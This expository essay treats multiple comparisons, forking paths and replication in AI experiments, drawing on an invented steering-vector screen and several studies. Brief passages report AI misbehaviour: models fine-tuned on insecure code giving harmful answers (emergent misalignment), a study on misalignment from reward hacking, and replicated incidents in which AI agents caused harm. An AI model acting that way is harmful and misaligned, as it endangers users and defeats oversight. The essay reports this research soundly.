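Many researchers think that routine adjustment does more harm than good. In *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that adjustment rests on the assumption that chance explains everything in the data, and that scientists have no reason to assume this. He also argued that adjustment makes scientists miss real effects, and he would rather they followed up some leads that turn out to be wrong.

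Adjustment makes real gains harder to detect. In the invented example, a dose with a true gain of 8 points would be significant 81% of the time without adjustment and 65% of the time with Dunnett's. If the only purpose of the screen is to pick a dose for a proper test, adjustment isn't relevant. It makes every p-value larger but doesn't change their order, so dose 2 is the best candidate either way.

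Rothman's objection to assuming that none of the effects are real is weaker for steering. An epidemiologist who studies ten unrelated exposures has little reason to think that all ten are harmless. But all four steering doses use the same vector, so if that vector has nothing to do with candour, none of them will make the model more candid. Besides, Holm's and Dunnett's methods also control the error rate when some doses work and others don't.

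*Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2012) proposes changing the estimates instead of the thresholds. It uses a multilevel model, which treats the effects as related and pulls each one towards the average, more strongly when the data are noisy. The four gains in the invented example average 2.25 points, and their spread is only somewhat larger than noise would produce. A simple version of the model lowers the estimated gain for dose 2 from 6 to about 3.8 points. This deals with the selection effect, which the adjusted p-values do not correct for. But four doses are too few to estimate reliably how much the doses really differ, and the result depends heavily on that estimate. The simple version also ignores the order of the doses.

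Rubin (2021), in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, argues that researchers should adjust alpha if one significant result out of several is enough for their claim. Rubin considers adjustment unnecessary if every test has to be significant, or if each test decides only its own hypothesis.

Before their analysis, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) set a demanding criterion of this kind in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*. They predicted that language models would use fewer tokens to review healthier code, and ran the same 465 code changes through three models. They would count the prediction as supported only if all three estimates were negative and at least two of the three intervals excluded zero. If there were no effect and the three results were independent, the results would meet this criterion by chance about 0.1% of the time, whereas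 at least one significant negative result would occur 7% of the time. The results are correlated because the models reviewed the same code, so the true figures are closer together. The analysis found that all three intervals excluded zero.

Bender and Lange (2001), in *Adjusting for multiple testing*, reply to the critics by separating two kinds of study. When a study tests several hypotheses to reach one final decision, they consider adjustment essential. In an exploratory study, they accept unadjusted tests as long as the researchers say the study is exploratory and confirm any significant result in a new study.

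These positions are closer than the titles suggest. The claim "dose 2 makes the model more candid" needs no adjustment if the team named dose 2 before the screen, since the other three doses are then irrelevant. Rubin would require an adjustment for the claim "some dose makes the model more candid", and so would Bender and Lange. But a team can word the second claim as if it were the first. It runs four doses, finds that dose 2 did best and writes a paper about dose 2, although it would have written the same paper about dose 3 if that had done best.

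### Which comparisons belong together

Someone who adjusts still has to choose which tests to count, and *AdaRare* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The paper is about fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs, but the statistical problem is the same. It divides the 45 comparisons from one batch of experiments into three families, according to the question each was meant to answer. It applies Holm's method within each family and then, as a check, across the whole batch. It does the same for a second batch, with 35 comparisons in four families.

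| Group of comparisons | Significant within its family | Significant in the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| First batch: adaptive control against simple schedules | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| First batch: adaptive control against fixed settings | 21 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| First batch: benefit of one added component | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| First batch, total | 36 of 45 | 32 of 45 |
| Second batch, total | 13 of 35 | 12 of 35 |

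The broad conclusion that adaptive control helps holds with either family of comparisons. The evidence for the added component was already weak, and using the wider family halves it. To be significant, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.01 in a family of five comparisons and below 0.0011 in a family of 45.

Smaller families raise the chance of a false positive in the paper as a whole. Each family in the first batch has its own 5% error rate, so the chance of at least one false positive in that batch can be as high as 15%. A reader who wants to know only whether the added component helps can reasonably use the family of five, but someone who judges the whole system by its significant results needs the larger family.

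In the steering vector team's experiment, dose 2 has a Bonferroni-adjusted p-value of 0.136 if the family is the four doses, and 0.27 if it also includes the four comparisons from the first look. Dose 2 is significant only if it is the only comparison in the family, which the team could have justified by naming dose 2 in advance.

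## What happened when screen results were tested on new tasks

A team has to test a lead like dose 2's on new tasks to find out whether it was due to chance. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) reports three such tests of a small coding agent and releases the result of every run.

This is a single preprint. AI agents built the variants, ran the experiments, and wrote the analysis scripts and the text. Other AI agents checked the results, and a human owner approved the machine time and each release. Readers can recompute the figures from the released runs, but they can't yet rebuild the variants because Nguyen is withholding the prompts while the competition behind the project is running.

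### Three leads on 48 tasks

Entrants in that competition write the prompts, tools and limits for an agent that runs on a fixed language model, Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Each task is a reported issue in a public Python project. The agent edits the project's code, and the task counts as solved if hidden tests then pass. The competition scores an entry at most once a day, on 58 tasks, and the score of an unchanged entry varies with a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. Nguyen therefore needed a local test to choose between variants.

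Each of the three attempts to improve the agent began with a screen, in which several variants of the baseline and the baseline itself tried the same 48 tasks twice. The variant with the most solved runs became the candidate. Nguyen then chose tasks that no screen had used, set the analysis and a pass rule, and only afterward ran the candidate and the baseline four times each on those tasks.

| Change in the candidate | Variants screened | Solved in the screen (candidate, baseline) | Lead in points | Solved in the confirmatory test (candidate, baseline) | Gain in points |
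|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 5 | 25, 19 of 96 | +6.2 | 62, 63 of 288 | −0.35 |
| New way of editing files | 2 | 22, 21 of 96 | +1.0 | 101, 103 of 512 | −0.39 |
| Added sub-agent | 2 | 25, 20 of 96 | +5.2 | 118, 97 of 512 | +4.10 |

None of the three candidates passed. To pass, a candidate needed a gain of at least 3.45 points (two of the 58 competition tasks) and a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025. It also had to stay within 1.2 times the baseline's running time, and its gain could not depend on a single repository (the software project a task comes from).

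In earlier work with a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, initial leads also disappeared on new tasks. One design solved 20 of 30 tasks, compared with 17 for the reference agent, but a revised version solved 19 of 40 further tasks, compared with 20 for the reference agent. Another design led the alternative by 20 to 16 on the first 30 tasks but, after revision, trailed it by 21 to 22 on the next 40.

### How large a lead chance would produce

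The baseline took part in all three screens, so Nguyen had six baseline runs of each task. From their variation, he estimated that run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 2.1 points for one arm's score and 2.9 points for the difference between two arms. These figures are close to the standard errors of 2 and 2.83 points in the invented example, although those also account for the choice of tasks. The baseline failed 34 of the 48 tasks in all six runs, so nearly all of the noise came from the other 14.

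If no variant differed from the baseline, the best of five would still lead it by 2.4 points on average, and the best of two by 1.2. The probability of a lead at least as large as the one observed would be 0.09 for the prompt, 0.59 for the file editing and 0.10 for the sub-agent, so none of the three leads was unusual for a screen in which no variant works. Nguyen did this calculation after seeing the results and offers it only as a guide for planning. It assumes that noise is normally distributed and equally large in every variant.

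All five variants in the first screen beat the baseline, four with a changed prompt and one with a different limit on the length of the model's reasoning. These results are not independent evidence, because all five variants were compared with the same baseline score of 19 solved runs. That was the lowest of the baseline's three scores on these tasks; the other two were 21 and 20. Against a score of 20, the best prompt variant would have led by 5.2 points instead of 6.2.

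The prompt variant is the closest real counterpart to dose 2. Its lead, like dose 2's, was slightly more than twice the standard deviation of a difference, and it was the best of five candidates, while dose 2 is the best of four. The lead disappeared on 72 new tasks.

Subtracting the lead expected if the variants were equally good from the observed leads gives +3.8, −0.2 and +4.0 points. The confirmatory results were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10, so the discounted figure was close in two cases and much too high for the prompt, the first case. Three cases are too few to say how well this discount works in general.

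A larger screen could have ranked the variants better, but Nguyen estimates that reducing the noise in a difference from 2.9 points to about 1 would take 830 runs per arm, more than the 512 in his largest confirmatory tests.

### The sub-agent variant

The variant with an added sub-agent came closest to passing. It succeeded in 21 more runs than the baseline, a gain of 4.10 points, which exceeded the required 3.45. On these 128 tasks, the standard deviation of the difference due to run-to-run noise is 1.44 points, so the gain was 2.9 standard deviations. The two agents very likely differ on these tasks.

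The pass rule was meant to show whether the gain would also hold in other repositories. Tasks from the same repository tend to succeed and fail together, so the test treated each of the 19 repositories as one unit. Assuming no average gain, it generated 9,999 datasets by randomly choosing, for each repository, whether to flip the sign of all its results. About 4% of these datasets gave a test statistic at least as large as the real one, for a one-sided p-value of 0.0405. Using every possible combination of signs gives 0.0360. Both p-values are above 0.025.

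Both results can be right because the two tests divide the same gain by different standard errors. The test statistic over repositories was 1.95, which implies a standard error of about 2.1 points instead of 1.44. It is larger because the gain was spread unevenly across repositories. Nine repositories gained, six lost and four stayed the same. Three repositories, with 27 of the 128 tasks, together gained the equivalent of 4.25 tasks solved in all four runs, while the net gain over all 19 was 5.25. A different set of repositories might contain few like those three. Still, the gain was at least 2.94 points whichever repository Nguyen left out.

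The sub-agent may still have an effect, even though the test did not confirm one. Nguyen estimated beforehand that the test would detect a true gain of the required size only about half the time, so a useful variant could easily fail. With a standard error of 2.1 points, an approximate 95% interval for the gain runs from 0 to 8.2 points, which includes both no effect and more than twice the required gain. A gain concentrated in a few repositories is especially hard to confirm. In simulations of the pass rule on a larger set of 200 tasks, a gain of 5.2 points spread evenly passed about 90% of the time, but a gain confined to four repositories passed only 25% of the time.

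The other two failures are more informative. The same calculation gives an interval of −4.2 to +3.5 points for the new prompt and −2.5 to +1.7 for the new way of editing files. The first rules out anything like the 6.2-point lead from the screen, and the second also rules out a gain of the required size. (With so few repositories, these intervals are only approximate.)

There are also reasons to discount the sub-agent's gain. It was the third candidate to get a confirmatory test, and its p-value is not adjusted for that. Dividing the 0.025 threshold by three would lower it to 0.0083. The baseline also did slightly worse this time, solving 97 runs, compared with 103 on the same 128 tasks in the earlier test of the file-editing variant. Against the earlier score, the sub-agent's gain would have been 2.9 points, less than the rule required.

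As that comparison shows, these tasks had been used before. Nguyen registered this before the test, and also registered that the sub-agent variant had never run on them but was built after the earlier result was known. A repair of the variant, also mentioned in the registration, used an automatic scan of the commands from the earlier test, but not information about which tasks had been solved. The earlier result may have had very little influence on the variant, but the test can't measure that influence.

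Nguyen concludes that any further test of the sub-agent needs tasks that no experiment has used. He would learn little about other repositories from a rerun on the same 128 tasks. Run-to-run noise makes up about half of the variance over repositories, so the results of two tests on the same tasks would have a correlation of roughly 0.5. Even if the sub-agent had no average effect elsewhere, he could expect a rerun to show a gain of about 2 points.

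Unused tasks are running out. Nguyen's experiments have used 479 of the 579 validated tasks, and 68 of the remaining 100 come from one repository. Of the used tasks, 216 served only to compare prompt formats. These could count as fresh for a new candidate if nobody used the results on individual tasks to design it.

### A study whose results mostly held

Wang and Song (2026) had much more success with held-out data in *When the Text Is Silent*. They studied whether language models that label texts for researchers fill gaps in a text with things they remember. One text says only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. A model asked for the occupation stated or implied in the text should answer that it can't tell, but GPT-5.6 Luna classified her occupation as entertainment. Wang and Song compared such answers with the answers models gave when the same text used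 an invented name.

The researchers used 995 public figures, each with up to four control names, and treated a figure and its controls as one cluster. Before collecting any data, they set aside 695 clusters for testing and kept 300 for exploration. From the exploration results they drew up ten predictions for each of three models. They then locked the predictions and the analysis, and tested the predictions once on the held-out clusters, with Holm's adjustment for multiple tests. They report that 29 of the 30 predictions held.

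This figure overstates the result. Ten of the predictions were that Claude Sonnet 5.5 would show no effect, and for those a nonsignificant result counts as a success. Of the 11 predicted effects that Wang and Song list, 10 were confirmed. Two of those 10 concern safeguards, a reminder and the masking of names, which reduced the unsupported labels to zero. The measured reduction therefore equals the original effect on occupations with the sign reversed. The table shows the other nine predicted effects.

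| Effect (GPT-5.6 Luna unless noted) | 300 exploration clusters | 695 held-out clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered occupation | 18.6 points | 16.3 points |
| Remembered age | 17.7 points | 13.8 points |
| Remembered country | 8.1 points | 6.2 points |
| Increase for occupation under a threat of removal for low accuracy | 8.9 points | 8.7 points |
| Increase for occupation with a bonus for specific answers | 8.2 points | 14.2 points |
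| Leadership rating (1 to 10) for an applicant with a famous name | +0.363 | +0.152, not confirmed |
| The same rating by Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.250 | +0.298 |
| Leadership rating for an applicant who once met a famous person | +0.283 | +0.149 |
| Estimated income (0 to 3) for an applicant who once met a famous person | +0.132 | +0.145 |

The estimated effect for the failed prediction shrank by more than half. On the held-out clusters alone, its interval of 0.045 to 0.262 corresponds to an unadjusted p-value of about 0.006, which Holm's method raised to 0.14. The prediction would have passed if the family had contained only the 11 predicted effects. It therefore failed partly because the effect was smaller and partly because the family also included the tests where Wang and Song expected no effect.

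### Why one set of results held and the other did not

The most important difference is the size of the effects relative to the noise. If the exploration clusters were as variable as the held-out ones, the 18.6-point effect on occupations was about eight standard errors from zero. The best of 100 comparisons with no real effect would average about 2.5 standard errors, so selection could account for only a small part of the occupations effect. Nguyen's best lead was about two standard deviations of run-to-run noise, and selection could account for all of it.

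Sample size contributed to this. Wang and Song had 300 clusters for exploration alone, while each of Nguyen's screens had 48 tasks, and the baseline failed every time on most of those tasks. Wang and Song's comparison was also unusually clean, because GPT-5.6 Luna never supplied the famous person's occupation, age or country for an invented name when the text didn't state it.

Wang and Song selected their predictions after looking at the exploration data, and six of the nine estimates in the table are smaller on the held-out clusters. But most of the effects they selected were much larger than the noise, whereas Nguyen had to choose between variants whose scores differed by a few solved runs. Wang and Song were also describing something a model already does, while Nguyen was trying to improve an agent, and most changes to a prompt or a tool probably don't improve one.

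Their confirmatory test was also easier in one respect, because the held-out clusters contained new names but used the same models and text templates. An effect that depended on the wording of those short texts would therefore have passed. Nguyen's rule required evidence that a gain would extend to other software projects. The 16.3 points are good evidence about other famous names in texts of this kind, but weaker evidence about the longer, messier documents that researchers usually label.

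### New tasks and new models

Many studies called replications test a result on another model instead of on new tasks. Reusing the tasks shows whether the result is peculiar to the first model, but not whether it depended on which tasks the researchers happened to draw. Testing the same model on new tasks would show that. If certain tasks happen to favour an effect in most models, a chance result can seem to replicate across several of them. Newer models may also have seen published tasks in training.

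*When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) separates two of these questions. It first repeats an earlier study with the same prompts, data and method, then tests whether the main findings hold for other families of models. The second step has a practical reason. The original study used three versions of GPT that OpenAI had scheduled for shutdown in 2026, and nobody can test the original result on new tasks once those models are gone.

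In a completed replication on new models, Dhoot (2026) tested an earlier result about when models' written reasoning can be trusted. The effect had the same direction in 11 models from six families, but its size ranged from +0.03 to +0.38. Results can therefore agree on the direction of an effect while differing widely in its size.

Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that AI systems developed methods for reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model, and that the strongest methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The held-out benchmark is the more important check for selection bias, because the strongest of many methods will look better than it is on the benchmarks used to pick it.

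Attempts to replicate emergent misalignment have had mixed results. In the original study, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Tennant, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, also found the effect in smaller open models and with dangerous medical advice instead of code. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a post on a personal blog, describes a failure to reproduce it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with QLoRA, a memory-saving training method. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a related study with a different kind of training, reports inconsistent results.

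These attempts don't show that the original result was a chance finding. The failed one used a different training method, which alone could explain the failure. The successful ones varied the model or the training data, so chance is a poor explanation for the effect as a whole, but they don't show how large the effect would be in the original models on new questions. Replicators can also disagree about what they have reproduced. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, from March 2025, repeated the original training of GPT-4o with the same data and settings. Its conclusion, given in the title, disputes the interpretation of the model's answers, not a p-value.

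*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), the largest set of replications, reconstructs 108 individual reported incidents in which AI agents caused harm and runs each situation on five current models. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of these sessions, compared with 0% to 1% in matched controls, most of which kept the task and removed only the hazard. Across the five models, the evidence supported 32 of the replications and was suggestive for 23. Because people report the occasions when something went wrong, some incidents would be expected not to replicate even if the underlying risk is real. One company's safety filter also left gaps in the data by returning empty replies in 30 of the replications.

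These studies are too few and too different to estimate how often screen results in AI safety hold up. According to *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a proposal for a team to do such work, nobody had yet systematically tried to verify the field's empirical papers.

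## What disclosure repairs and what it does not

Until someone tests a screen's result on new tasks, readers have to judge it from the team's account. If the team reports only that dose 2 gained 6 points with a p-value of 0.034, it leaves out a first look, three other doses and a change of measure. In 2016 the American Statistical Association asked researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, how they decided which data to collect, every analysis they ran and every p-value they computed. *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, a post on a statistics blog, quotes the association's reason, which is that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing at least how many analyses the researchers ran, which ones, and how they chose what to report.

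A screen with a second look needs a few more entries. For the invented example, a useful disclosure would look like this (the dates and the 20 prompts are invented too):

| What to state | Entry | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Every look and its date | 3 March and 17 March | Count the tests and see which result came first |
| What the team saw between looks | All scores and replies from the first look | Judge how far the first result could have shaped the profile |
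| Tasks reused | All 60 | Treat the second look as new replies, not as a new sample of tasks |
| Source of the development replies | 200 replies to 20 prompts, none among the 60 tasks | Check for shared tasks and estimate the error in the profile |
| All doses run | Four, each with its gain and standard error | Adjust the p-values, test for a trend, discount the best result |
| Status of each analysis | Rough measure planned, profile built after the first look, dose 2 picked out after the second | Tell planned tests from leads |

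What the team saw between looks is the hardest entry to write, because people rarely record what they notice while reading replies.

### Counting the disclosed tests

Two looks at four doses make eight tests. A reader who knows this can apply Bonferroni's correction, which raises the p-value for dose 2 from 0.034 to 0.27. If dose 2 had gained about 8.1 points instead of 6, its p-value would have been 0.004 before correction and 0.032 after, which is still significant. Without the disclosure, both results would have looked significant.

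A reader can also regroup the tests. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, studied how much of a model's response to a changed name in one question carries over to another question. They ran 223 confirmatory tests, applying Holm's correction within separate families, and 159 passed. They also show which 26 of those would no longer pass if all 223 tests formed one family.

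The same table labels each study's material as new or reused. From the table, a reader can work out that 35 of 67 tests passed in studies with new material and 70 of 93 in studies with reused material. The research questions differed between studies, so reuse may have nothing to do with the gap, but without the labels a reader would have no reason to look into it.

Even the correction for eight tests is incomplete for the steering team, because the first result shaped the profile. A p-value of 0.004 passes that correction. If the team had learned only "none" or the number of one dose from the first look, the threshold would be 0.0021, and the result would miss it. The team actually saw the scores and the replies, so no reader can work out the right correction.

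### Analyses the team would have run on other data

Many researchers would object that they can't be blamed for tests they never ran. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, answer this objection. They distinguish a researcher who picks one test in advance, a researcher who runs many tests and reports the best, and a researcher who runs a single test but would have run another if the data had looked different. They write the last case as

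$$T(y;\varphi(y))$$

where $y$ is the data, $T$ is the test, and $\varphi$ stands for all the choices behind it, such as which replies to exclude and which measure to use. Because $\varphi$ depends on $y$, the p-value no longer has its usual meaning. Gelman and Loken think this is how most of the problem arises, and they regret the word "fishing" because it suggests that researchers knowingly try one test after another.

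Suppose 30 of the 60 tasks are medical and 30 are legal, and a dose has no effect on either kind. The team plots the results, sees a larger difference on the legal tasks, thinks of a good reason for it, and tests only those tasks. The team can truthfully disclose a single test, but its false-positive rate is 9.75%, the same as if it had tested both groups and reported the better result.

Gelman and Loken discuss a well-known case of this kind, Daryl Bem's 2011 experiments on whether students can sense the future. Bem found a significant effect for erotic pictures and none for others, and he told critics that he had predicted the effect beforehand. Gelman and Loken have no reason to doubt this, but they point out that his theory would also have fitted other results. If the students had done significantly worse than chance on the erotic pictures, Bem could have explained that arousal interfered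 with their foresight.

A p-value is a statement about data that nobody observed, so researchers who use one have to accept questions about what they would have done with other data. Criticizing them on those grounds may seem unfair, and Gelman and Loken admit that it is somewhat paradoxical.

In the invented example, one fork is easy to see. If the first look had shown a clear gain, the team would have reported it and never built a profile. When no dose has any effect, each look has a 15.6% chance of producing at least one significant result. The chance of at least one across both looks is about 29% if they are independent, and less if they are correlated. The team can't list other forks because it never faced those choices. For example, it might have chosen different text features if the replies at dose 3 had been shorter.

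Choices made before any test, such as whether to drop empty replies or cut off long ones, also count. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, sees little difference between choices about processing data and choices about analysing it. He also says that a single preregistered comparison, one the researcher recorded publicly in advance, is not his preferred solution.

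The team's reason for changing its measure may even have been sound. Gelman and Loken cite a remark by Humphreys and colleagues about researchers who have several reasonable measures. Such researchers may be right that the measure with a significant result is the least noisy, but still be wrong to base their conclusion on it alone.

### How far a scoring method can move a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices matter when a language model does the scoring. Social scientists increasingly use models to label texts, for example by whether a party manifesto takes right-wing economic positions, and then test whether groups of texts differ. They have to choose a model, a prompt and settings such as temperature. "Hacking" here means reaching wrong conclusions because of these choices, intentionally or not.

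Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one from ground-truth labels. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant effect in the ground truth, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. For hypotheses with a significant effect in the ground truth, at least one combination made the effect disappear in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant effect in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

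These figures describe what a determined cheat could do. A share of 94.4% is also what about 56 independent tests at the 5% level would produce, so it partly reflects how many combinations there were to choose from. The more relevant figure for an honest team is the risk from a single reasonable choice, which was about 31% for the best models and 50% for small ones. Most of these errors were missed effects. The risk was highest for p-values near 0.05, where it approached 70%. (Baumann and colleagues count a hypothesis as having no effect if its ground-truth p-value is above 0.05, so some of their false positives may be small real effects.)

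The percentages don't apply directly to a steering screen, which scores all arms the same way and compares replies to the same tasks. But the candour profile is also one of many scoring methods the team could have chosen, and the p-value of 0.034 is close to the threshold.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register these choices and report every combination they tried. A reader who sees that 20 of 40 combinations gave a significant result knows that the conclusion is fragile, but can't tell which half is right. Better labels did more to reduce false positives. The false-positive rate was around 10% when researchers used only 100 human-labelled texts, compared with 30 to 40% when they added model labels without a statistical correction. Corrections reduced the rate to its intended level but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

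### What stays wrong after full disclosure

Once the team says it reused all 60 tasks, readers know the second look is not independent evidence about other tasks. They still don't know what the results on other tasks would have been, which is why Nguyen wanted unused tasks for his sub-agent even though he had registered the reuse.

The 6-point estimate also remains too high. A reader can lower it to 3.9 points to account for the choice among four doses. The correction is larger if the team would have reported the best result from either look. With two independent looks on the same scale and no real effects, the best of the eight gains would average about 3.4 points, and subtracting that from 6 would leave 2.6. Neither correction accounts for the choice of profile, because nobody knows how many other profiles the team could have built.

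A team also cannot disclose faults that it doesn't know about. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes such a case. A harness is everything around a fixed model that affects its score, such as prompts, token limits and the code that reads its answers. An automated search for a better harness reported a large gain for a small model trained on the biology of ageing, and the gain held up on further data. Audits later found that the code had been sending the model the correct answer along with every question. Replication could not reveal this because the same code made every call. A complete and honest list of looks and tests would not have revealed it either.

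Xu and Chen then planted six known defects in such a pipeline, one at a time. When they replicated the results through the same pipeline, the distortion reappeared in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate.

### Caveats that get lost

A disclosure helps only readers who see it. Xu and Chen report that Tomar (2026) cited early versions of their paper as showing that harness search mostly repairs a limit that cuts off a model's reasoning. The paper's results for a small model fit that description, but its results for a larger one do not support extending it to every gain from a harness.

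Sometimes the caveat is already missing from the original paper. Gelman and Loken discuss a study that claimed to link men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers had measured arm circumference, and two of their three samples were students. In the invented example, "dose 2 raised the score on a profile fitted to 200 replies" could just as easily become "steering makes the model more candid", which is the version people will quote.

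It is also unclear how much readers discount a result when they see the disclosure. There seems to be no experiment in which readers judged the same result with and without a list of earlier looks, unreported doses and changed measures. The closest study is *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* (Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2020), in which 209 academics were asked how far they trusted research findings. Field and colleagues expected preregistration to increase trust, but the evidence was ambiguous. Readers may react differently to a list of second looks, which is a warning, than to preregistration, which is a mark of quality.

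### How papers from 2026 label their analyses

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026), a study of whether language models compute intermediate results that they don't write down, has the most detailed labels. An appendix gives the status and outcome of every analysis. "Pre-registered" means that Merin froze the thresholds before the run. "Rule before running" means that Merin thought of the analysis later but set a decision rule before seeing its result. The rest are exploratory analyses, pilots, or post hoc analyses with no decision rule.

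The notes beside the labels are at least as useful as the labels. In one study, Merin required a margin of 0.15 and found 0.118, so the result was unclear. The next study was also preregistered, but Merin set its threshold after seeing the first result and lowered it to 0.025. Word problems passed the new threshold but would have failed the old one. A reader who saw only the label "preregistered" would not know this. The steering team's second look needs the same kind of note.

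*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) puts labels beside its claims: [C] for confirmatory, [S] for secondary but preregistered, [PH] for post hoc and [E] for exploratory. Priest studied whether AI systems that handle complaints about banks give better remedies to people who write in a more educated style. Priest first did an exploratory analysis of 2,000 complaints, then ran the frozen analysis once on 1,000 new ones.

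On the new complaints, all the differences in how often people were offered money were below 0.5 percentage points. Priest also tested whether they were below 1 point, but chose that limit after seeing the results, so it treats the test only as a description of how large the differences were. Without this disclosure, the test would have looked like strong evidence that the differences don't matter.

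Xu and Chen go furthest in withholding conclusions. They ran one arm of their third study, on the Autocast forecasting questions, as exploration. They report that the harnesses scored within 0.7 points of a baseline that always gives the most common answer, and that the models gave a single answer in 93.1% to 96.8% of readable cases, but they draw no confirmatory conclusions. They had registered their fourth study in full, but downgraded all its results to descriptive after finding that they had not recorded digital fingerprints of the prompts before the first call on the replication data.

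Merin's table holds more information, but someone who quotes a sentence from the main text can easily omit the table. Priest's labels are more likely to be quoted because they are attached to the claims. For dose 2, a label such as "post hoc, reused tasks, best of four doses" would fit into the sentence that reports the gain.

### The dispute over the exploratory label

Researchers disagree about whether the label "exploratory" should lower a reader's confidence at all. In *Don’t Interfere with my Art*, a blog post he co-wrote after a 2018 psychology conference, Wagenmakers takes the strict view that researchers may explore as they like, but that their p-values, confidence intervals and Bayes factors then lose their meaning. P-values lose it because nobody knows how many comparisons were made, and Bayes factors because researchers tend to use the same data twice, first informally when they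 notice a pattern and then in the formal test.

With the narrower prior, the Bayes factor for dose 2 is 2.7. Someone who informally raises their odds on dose 2 after seeing the 6-point gain, and then multiplies them by 2.7, counts the same gain twice. If the informal increase was also a factor of 2.7, the odds have risen by a factor of 7.3 in total.

Höfler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a more practical reason. They accept that a researcher can look at the data and still make an unbiased choice, but others usually can't check this. They therefore want to count only preregistered analyses as confirmatory, even though this will misjudge some careful researchers. They also admit that researchers can get around preregistration by keeping a registration secret if the result is negative, or by registering so little that they remain free to explore.

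A gain of 20 points at dose 2 has a p-value of about $1.5 \times 10^{-12}$, which would be significant even after allowing for every second look that the team could have taken if it had seen only the rounded differences from the first. Taken literally, the strict view would make this gain as uninformative as a gain of 6. But a useless dose would also appear to gain 20 points if the team had fitted a 50-feature profile to the same replies that it scored. The same p-value can therefore be strong evidence or none, depending on how the team got it, and a good disclosure lets readers tell which it is.

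Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, agree that a result can't support a hypothesis if it is part of the reasoning behind that hypothesis. But they think readers can check this by examining the published reasoning, without knowing when the researchers thought of the hypothesis. A result can support the hypothesis it inspired if that hypothesis also follows from independent theory and evidence. A result may also settle one detail of a theory, which a second, independent result can then test.

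They add that exploratory tests have their own advantages, because researchers are less committed to a prediction, can choose a better analysis when the planned one doesn't fit, and can take up reviewers' suggestions. They claim only that some exploratory tests can be more compelling than some confirmatory ones, not that this is typical.

The invented example partly supports them. The team made its steering vector to increase candour, so it had reason to expect a gain before it saw any data. The second look can therefore count as a test of whether steering increases candour, but not of whether dose 2 is the right strength, since the only reason to prefer dose 2 to dose 3 is its score.

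Their check works less well for the profile. The team could build the profile from the text features that happened to shift towards candour in the first look, and still justify each one without mentioning the scores. Hedging words, for example, are obviously related to candour, so a reader would find nothing circular in the reasoning. Yet such a profile can show a significant gain from a useless dose about 47% of the time, as in the earlier calculation with 20 features. Rubin and Donkin require the second result to be independent of the first, but they mean that it comes from a different test, and different tests of the same 60 tasks can still be affected by the same chance variation.

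Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, would question whether that 47% matters. Many supporters of preregistration say that it shows how severe a test was, and Rubin replies that philosophers define severity in different ways. For Deborah Mayo, a claim has passed a severe test if it would probably not have done so well had it been false. For Karl Popper, severity is

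$$\frac{p(e \mid h, b)}{p(e \mid b)}$$

where $e$ is the evidence, $h$ is the hypothesis and $b$ is the background knowledge. Popper's formula contains nothing about how the researchers arrived at the hypothesis or how many others they tried.

The two definitions give very different answers for dose 2. Let $h$ be a true gain of 6 points and $e$ a significant gain. The probability of $e$ is 56% if $h$ is true and 2.5% if the dose does nothing. If the background knowledge makes these two cases equally likely, the overall probability of $e$ is 29%, and Popper's severity is 0.56/0.29, or 1.9, whether the team tried one dose or a hundred. Mayo's severity is roughly one minus the p-value. It is 0.97 if dose 2 was the only test, 0.89 with Dunnett's adjustment for four doses, and at least 0.73 for eight planned tests. It is unknown for a profile shaped by the first result.

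Popper's approach doesn't justify the claim about dose 2, though. As Rubin explains, Popper also wanted a crucial test, in which the hypothesis and a serious rival predict different results. An obvious rival here is that dose 2 suits these 60 tasks and has no average effect on others. Both explanations predict a gain on these tasks, so the second look can't distinguish between them.

Rubin's other argument applies to Mayo's definition too. Supporters of preregistration often call it "a plan, not a prison" and allow researchers to depart from the plan when the data give them reason to. Rubin objects that the false-positive rate is then unknown, because nobody can tell how often researchers would depart from the plan if they repeated the study many times. If the steering team had registered its rough measure but remained free to replace it, a reader would know no more about the error rate than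 if the team had registered nothing.

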